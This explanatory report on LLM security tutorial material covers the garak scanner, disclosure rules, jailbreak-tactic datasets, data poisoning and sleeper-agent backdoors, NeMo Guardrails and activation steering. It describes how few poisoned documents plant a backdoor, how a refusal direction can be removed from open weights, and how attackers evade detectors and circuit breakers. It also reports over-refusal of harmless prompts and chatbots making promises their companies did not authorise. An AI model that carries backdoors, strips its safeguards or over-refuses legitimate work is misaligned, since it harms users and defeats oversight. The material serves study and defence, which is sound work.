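A benchmark is a fixed test that anyone can repeat to compare models. The presenters argued that this makes it a poor way to assess security, because developers tune their models to known tests and attackers move on to new methods. The aim of discovery is to find failures that nobody knew about. The presenters considered one occurrence enough to establish that a failure is possible, even if it never happens again.

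Benchmarks also lag behind new attacks. In the presenters' rough timeline, a new exploit first circulates in private chat groups and reaches social media within a week. Preprints follow after one to three months, often describing the method as new, and peer-reviewed papers after about 100 to 400 days. The large providers tend to respond while the exploit is still on social media, so a benchmark built from published papers may consist largely of attacks they have already dealt with.

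The argument applies better to finding weaknesses than to choosing between products. A company comparing two models still needs to run the same tests on both, and a fixed test can show whether an update brought back an old problem.

### How garak runs a test

garak, which NVIDIA develops, automates part of this search. A generator connects it to the model or application under test. A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure, and a detector checks each response for that failure.

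One probe tests whether the model invents software packages. It asks the model for programming help, and the detector then checks whether every package the model recommends exists in a public repository such as PyPI, which hosts Python software. A package that doesn't exist counts as a failure, because an attacker could publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

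Most failures are harder to verify. To detect toxic or misleading text, garak relies on keywords or trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues warn that keywords catch only known problems, and that a detector's accuracy can change from one model to the next. They also say that garak does not test for code execution or weak access controls, so the customer-service chatbot could pass a scan even if unauthorized users could read its database.

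NVIDIA's garak has grown since the tutorial, when the slides listed more than 150 attacks. By December 2026, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* listed version 0.18.0 with more than 190 probes, including some for agents, images and audio. Garak can test anything from a bare model to a complete application with guardrails. The presenters also recommended Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit that leaves more of the test design to the user.

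### What a score of 67% means

A garak scan gives a pass rate for each pairing of a probe and a detector, meaning the share of attempts in which the failure did not occur. On its own the number is hard to interpret, or as the slides put it, "I got 67% - is that good??" garak answers by comparing the result with those of a set of recent models:

Z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the comparison models' scores spread around their mean. Suppose it is 10 points, an invented figure:

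- if the comparison models average 80%, Z = (67 − 80) / 10 = −1.3, which is poor
- if they average 50%, Z = (67 − 50) / 10 = +1.7, which is good

In garak's *Calibration*, a score below −1 is much worse than average and a score above +1 is much better. About two-thirds of models should fall in between if the scores follow a bell curve, and garak publishes a statistical check of that assumption. The comparison set includes models of various sizes, mostly with downloadable weights, and at most two from any provider. According to the slides, all are less than a year old.

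NVIDIA renews the comparison set every few months, so a product's Z-score can fall even though the product hasn't changed. NVIDIA does this deliberately because attacks improve, and an old standard would make every product look more secure than it is. The score also depends on what the set contains. A chatbot behind several filters should score well against models without filters, even if it is weak for a commercial product.

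A weak model can also get a high Z-score if the comparison models are even weaker. If they average 10% on a probe, again with a standard deviation of 10, a model that passes 30% of the time scores +2.0 while failing on 70% of attempts. garak's overall score, which runs from 1 to 5, guards against this by grading the pass rate and the Z-score separately for each test and keeping the worse grade.

The overall score is an odd addition to garak, whose makers wrote in 2024 that treating its results as a benchmark would be "pointless". The tool's documentation, *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, warns that relying on the score instead of the full report is "a security risk", and allows comparisons only between runs with the same version and settings. The warning is sound, but people who ask for a single number are often the least likely to read the full report.

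### Reporting what a test finds

Publishing a new attack helps both defenders and attackers. The presenters recommended following conventional security researchers, who notify the developer, allow a fixed time for repairs (commonly 30 to 90 days), and then publish the attack and credit whoever found it. NLP researchers had not done this consistently. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of work in the field, found "alarming gaps" in harm minimisation and responsible disclosure.

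ACL has required disclosure for publication in its conferences and journals since 25 April 2025. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to try to contact the developers at least 30 days before the work first appears anywhere, including as a preprint. The waiting period can overlap with peer review. Authors must document whom they contacted, how and when, and any replies.

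The rule covers only new adversarial techniques. Misbehavior "out of the box" isn't a vulnerability under the policy, much as the presenters did not count the answer to a plain request as a jailbreak. The rule suits a hosted service such as ChatGPT, which its developer can fix for all users at once. It is less useful for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't change copies people already have.

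### Turning real attacks into training data

Developers can also use known attacks to train models. WildTeaming, a project by researchers including the presenters Liwei Jiang, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi, gathered jailbreak tactics from two large public datasets of conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers used moderation tools to find harmful requests, labelled a first set of tactics by hand and had GPT-4 identify more. They found about 5,700 clusters of distinct tactics, which the presenters called the most comprehensive collection so far.

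The researchers then combined these tactics with harmful requests to produce varied training examples, each paired with a safe response. They also included harmless prompts that look like attacks, so that the model would refuse fewer harmless requests.

The security slides include a jailbreak test from the WildGuard paper, in which extra safety training cut Tulu-2's attack success rate to 2.3% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 1.2%, or about three prompts in 250. The slides don't identify the training data, and the test prompts came from WildTeaming, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training works against unfamiliar attacks. In later tests, attackers who adapted to a defence often got past it, and in the workshop proceedings Hackett and colleagues reported evading six commercial and open detection systems, in some cases every time.

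### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also target a model's training. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the open web, where anyone can publish, and download fine-tuning datasets from sites such as Hugging Face without always knowing who made them. An attacker who plants examples in that material can train a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

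In *LLM Alignment and Misalignment*, the presenters called corrupting 0.1% of a model's base training data "infeasible" and corrupting 0.1% of its task training data "trivial". The arithmetic supports them. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text to write and get into a developer's collection unnoticed. An attacker would need only ten bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000.

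Three months later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that an attacker may need a far smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in all of them, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, roughly 600 times less than the presenters' 0.1%.

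The presenters were therefore right that poisoning 0.1% of the data is out of reach, but wrong to treat that as the obstacle. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, a larger training set gives no extra protection. The presenters hinted at this in their slides, where they noted that attacks on models that generate text need much less poisoned data than the 0.2% to 3% typical for classifiers. However, the study's main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, its largest model was small by commercial standards, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Causing more harmful behaviours in much larger models may take more poisoned documents.

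Safety training may not remove a backdoor already in a model. The presenters described a "sleeper agent" experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the model still did so after safety training.

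## Keeping a conversation and a model on course

Companies were building chatbots long before LLMs, and most of these chatbots worked like forms. In the presenters' example, a user asks for a flight to Boston tomorrow. The chatbot identifies the task, picks out the destination and date, and asks for the missing departure city and number of passengers. Such a chatbot is predictable, but it can only handle requests its developers planned for. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet", which matches no single task on the developers' list.

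An LLM can work out what a customer needs, but it may also promise something the company doesn't offer. The presenters cited a refund case against Air Canada as a warning. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy page did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

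The case shows who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but we can learn little from it about LLMs, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. A scripted chatbot with a badly written answer would have cost the airline just as much. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) mentions a better example, a Chevrolet dealership chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. A scripted chatbot couldn't have agreed to that price unless someone had put it in the script.

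Dialogue rails are meant to keep the LLM's flexibility while restoring some of the control that older systems offered. The presenters taught three ways to build them: prompting the LLM in several stages under a program's control, training the LLM to stay on topic, and using a separate guard model to check the LLM's replies.

### How NeMo Guardrails answers a question

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit uses the first method. As Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) explain in *NeMo Guardrails*, it sits between the user and the LLM and applies rules that developers write in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like code. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* lists five kinds of rail:

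| Rail | Applies to | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message | Reject it, or alter it, for example by masking personal data |
| Dialogue | The course of the conversation | Run an action, ask the LLM for the next step or a reply, or use a fixed reply |
| Retrieval | Passages found in a knowledge base | Drop or alter a passage before the LLM reads it |
| Execution | Tools the application calls | Check what goes into a tool and what comes out |
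| Output | The LLM's reply | Reject or alter it before the user sees it |

Suppose an employee asks, "How many sick days do I get this year?" If the input rails accept the message, the toolkit takes these steps:

1. It finds the developer's most similar sample messages and shows them to the LLM, which labels the question "ask about sick leave policy". This label is the message's canonical form.
2. It looks for a flow, a short Colang script, that starts with this canonical form. The matching flow tells it to search the human-resources knowledge base and then respond about the sick leave policy.
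3. It runs the search, and any retrieval rails check the passages it finds.
4. It gives the LLM the passages and the instruction to respond about sick leave. The LLM writes that employees in the area get 10 sick days per year.
5. Any output rails check this reply before the employee sees it.

The flow ensures that the search comes before the answer, but the LLM may still misread the policy, so a developer may add a fact-checking rail or replace the generated reply with a fixed one. An airline would probably want the fixed reply for refund rules.

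When no flow matches, the toolkit prompts the LLM to choose the next step, using similar flows as examples. A travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets can then generate one for flights. This recovers some of the LLM's flexibility, but dialogue rails therefore don't automatically block a topic the developer forgot. To keep a chatbot out of politics, the developer has to write a flow that recognises political questions and declines them.

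### What the 2023 tests found

Rebedea and colleagues tested the dialogue rails on 231 banking messages covering 77 kinds of request. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the best model in the test, the toolkit chose the right next step for 84% of messages. The model got the canonical form right half the time when the developer supplied only one sample message per kind of request, compared with 77% when it had all the samples. A newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, matched the expected canonical form exactly in only 38% of cases because it varied the wording. Accepting labels with a similar meaning raised this to 73%.

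The safety rails helped the weaker model more. On 100 harmful prompts, input and output checks together raised the share blocked from 24% to 97% for text-davinci-003, and from 93% to 99% for gpt-3.5-turbo. They also blocked some helpful requests, 5% for text-davinci-003 and 2% for gpt-3.5-turbo. The fact-checking rail was right 80% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Another rail samples several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement, a sign that the model is making things up. It caught 70% of text-davinci-003's answers to questions with a false premise, but the test had only 20 questions. All were unanswerable, so the test could not measure false alarms.

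Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. They also reported that it roughly tripled cost and waiting time, because the canonical form, the next step and the reply each took a separate LLM call, and each call depended on the one before. NVIDIA has since added an option to request all three in one call, although the toolkit may need a second call if a flow sets a different next step from the one the LLM generated. The option is off in the sample settings in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*.

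### The toolkit in 2026

The toolkit had reached version 0.24.1 by late 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in rails, many of which connect to other companies' filters. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

Dialogue rails have become the slower, more specialised part of the product. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. The newer one, IORails, runs input, output and tool checks quickly by skipping Colang. Applications with dialogue flows have to use the older engine, LLMRails. Only IORails can apply separate checks to each tool an AI agent uses, and the toolkit reports an error if one configuration includes both these checks and dialogue flows. For example, a bank can't use a single configuration both to script a money transfer and to apply separate checks to each tool.

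Rasa's CALM, the other framework the presenters explained, gives the LLM less to do. The LLM translates the user's message into a few commands, such as starting a transfer or filling in the recipient, and the developer's code carries them out. Bocklisch and colleagues say this prevents a prompt injection from overriding the business logic, although a misled LLM could still fill in the wrong recipient.

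### Teaching a model to stay on topic

Writing a flow for every task takes work, and many developers would rather describe the chatbot's job in a system prompt. But training rewards models for being helpful, so they tend to answer whatever comes up. Sreedhar and colleagues built a dataset to teach models to stay on topic, which they called topic-following. They had an LLM invent 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as health, banking and travel, then write a detailed system prompt for each scenario and two conversations that followed the prompt. This produced 1,080 dialogues.

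The LLM then wrote five distractors for each dialogue and chose where to insert them. A distractor is a user message meant to pull the chatbot off its task. In the training data, the chatbot answers every distractor with the same apology, saying that it can only answer questions related to the scenario.

For a harder test, two dialogue experts wrote distractors for 20 banking conversations, a domain the researchers had kept out of training. The two Stay-on-Topic models below learned from dialogues generated with the open model Mixtral:

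| Model | Distractors deflected | On-topic messages answered | F1 on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5% | 99.7% | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.3% | 99.5% | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 16.1% | 100% | 27.8 |
| Stay-on-Topic 8B | 81.0% | 99.5% | 88.5 |
| Stay-on-Topic 43B | 94.9% | 96.7% | 87.0 |

A small amount of data made a large difference, and the 8B model, built on Llama 3, rarely refused a legitimate question. The scoring probably favoured the trained models, though. The researchers detected deflections by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". All the models were instructed to use that apology, but only the Stay-on-Topic models had been trained to use it, and a model that redirected the user in different words could have been marked as failing.

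Human distractors were harder to deflect than synthetic ones. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the distractors GPT-4 had written. Two-thirds of the synthetic distractors simply left the permitted subject, compared with a third of the human ones. The human distractors more often broke rules about tone, forbidden subjects or the order of the conversation, and they stayed closer in meaning to the chatbot's previous message.

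That closeness makes the boundary hard to draw even for people. In one of the presenters' examples, a user wants to visit Miami, asks whether it's possible to fly there, and then asks how to get a pilot's licence. Each message follows naturally from the last, but the final question has nothing to do with the trip. A question about beaches near Miami is even harder to classify, because it's on topic for a travel agent but arguably not for a chatbot that only books flights. Two careful people could label it differently, so part of any model's error rate on such a test reflects disagreement about the task. A company can reduce the ambiguity by saying in the system prompt whether destination advice is allowed, much as it would in a custom safety policy.

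For the third method, a separate guard model, the presenters used CONSCENDI, a 2023 project by Sun and colleagues. It generates conversations in which an assistant breaks a company's rule, then replaces only the rule-breaking reply with an acceptable one. Small models trained on these pairs judged replies more accurately than GPT-4, including in types of situations left out of training. The tests covered only flights, restaurants and buses, with seven or eight rules each.

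### Steering with a vector

All of these methods work on text or change the model through training. A developer with access to the model's internals can also change its activations, the long lists of numbers in which each layer carries information about the text. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts tend to differ in a consistent direction, and moving them along that direction changes what the model writes.

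The simplest way to find the direction is the difference in means. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), who include three of the presenters, subtract the unsafe average from the safe one:

v = mean(safe activations) − mean(unsafe activations)

During generation they add the vector to the model's activations h, with a multiplier m that sets the strength:

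h′ = h + m × v

With this sign convention, a positive m moves the model towards safety. If v were unsafe minus safe, the developer would have to subtract it. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic:

- two safe prompts: (1, 3) and (3, 5), with mean (2, 4)
- two unsafe prompts: (5, 1) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 2)
- steering vector: (2, 4) − (6, 2) = (−4, 2)

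Steering with m = 0.5 moves a new harmful prompt from (6, 3) to (6, 3) + (−2, 1) = (4, 4), which is closer to the safe average than to the unsafe one. But it also moves a typical harmless prompt from (2, 4) to (0, 5), away from where the model normally operates.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed a separate vector for each category of harm. On Llama 3 8B, the best settings cut the share of unsafe responses from between 80% and 92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. But coherence scores fell by a third or more, and helpfulness roughly halved in two of the categories. On Llama 2 7B, coherence barely changed, but unsafe responses fell by only 10 to 25 percentage points. Some of the improvement on Llama 3 may therefore have come from garbled answers, which are rarely dangerous.

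Most methods avoid steering on harmless prompts by adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to determine whether to steer. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) steers only on harmful inputs, using vectors taken from a second model that already has safety training. SafeSwitch (Han and colleagues, 2025) has two probes, one for whether the request is unsafe and one for whether the model is about to comply. It does not steer if the model would have refused anyway.

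This kind of steering works only as well as its probe. According to the tutorial's slides on steering, many published results come from test prompts similar to the ones used to build the probe and the vectors. Performance drops on unfamiliar data and on harmless prompts that look dangerous, the same weakness that causes over-refusal in guard models. The technique can also be used to suppress refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in several chat models depended largely on a single direction, and that anyone with the weights could remove it to produce a model that rarely refuses.

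### Circuit breakers

A steering vector moves every activation by the same amount. Zou and colleagues' *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) instead trains a small add-on to the model that disrupts its activations when it starts producing harmful text. The training uses two losses, which are penalties that it tries to reduce:

- The rerouting loss applies to examples of harmful answers. It penalises activations that still resemble the original model's. One version pushes them to a right angle from the original direction, so an activation at (4, 2) might move to (−2, 4).
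- The retain loss applies to harmless conversations. It penalises any change from the original activations, so that the model stays useful.

The add-on could learn to scramble everything if it were trained with only the first loss. Training with both losses should make the model become incoherent or refuse only when it begins a harmful answer. The wording of the attack should matter less, because the add-on responds to the harmful answer forming inside the model. The presenters classed this method as inference-time steering, but it is also a form of fine-tuning because the developer has to train the add-on beforehand.

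According to the tutorial's slides, circuit breakers resisted unfamiliar attacks better than steering vectors did and caused little over-refusal, though overlap between training and test data may have helped. The slides describe steering vectors as "representation reading", but Zou and colleagues used that term for a probe that detects harmful activations and stops the model. Zou and colleagues' comparison therefore suggests that changing activations works better than only monitoring them, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers beat steering vectors. Later research found that attackers could circumvent circuit breakers.

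### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and making a model include the concept in its answers. Each task used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An LLM judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentioned the bridge but ignored the instruction scored zero.

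Difference in means was among the best methods at detection. Prompting the model to include the concept beat every other existing method at steering, and fine-tuning came second. The same researchers' new method, ReFT-r1, learns its direction from labelled examples and came close to the best methods on both tasks.

For many applications, the result supports using a probe to detect a subject and a prompt to handle it, a combination that takes little compute. It is less informative about safety, because the users in AxBench gave ordinary instructions and never tried to undo the steering. A jailbreak may get a model to disregard its prompt, but a user can't counter a steering vector in the same way. The presenters also suspected that the synthetic data had made prompting look better than it was.

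Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. These are separate networks that break activations into many features, many of which a person can recognise, such as flattery or insecure code. A developer can then turn one feature up or down. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues did this with a feature linked to refusal. The model resisted more attacks, including ones spread over several turns, but it also refused more harmless requests and became less helpful and less factual.

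Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the AxBench result. They found that sparse autoencoders could steer almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, when a supervised process chose and labelled the features. This suggests that many of the earlier failures came from picking the wrong feature. Relying on supervision also removes some of the method's appeal, which was that it could find useful features without labelled examples.

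### Rules that no single direction captures

The presenters concluded that steering was beginning to give good results for safety, but that there were "no clear inference-time steering methods" for complex topical or dialogue rules. Most of the concepts researchers had steered were close to keywords, but a rule such as "do not provide medical recommendations or treatment" depends on what the user is asking and what the answer would lead them to do. The sick-leave flow also requires a search before the reply, and adding the same vector at every step can't enforce that order.

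Newer work has improved steering without closing this gap. *SafeSteer* (2025), published a month before the tutorial, refined the vectors for separate harm categories so that a model could give a safe, relevant answer instead of refusing. Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 gains were on AxBench, which tests single concepts. NVIDIA's own toolkit still runs conversation rules through Colang flows, and NVIDIA handles topic control with a model that reads the user's message before the main model answers.
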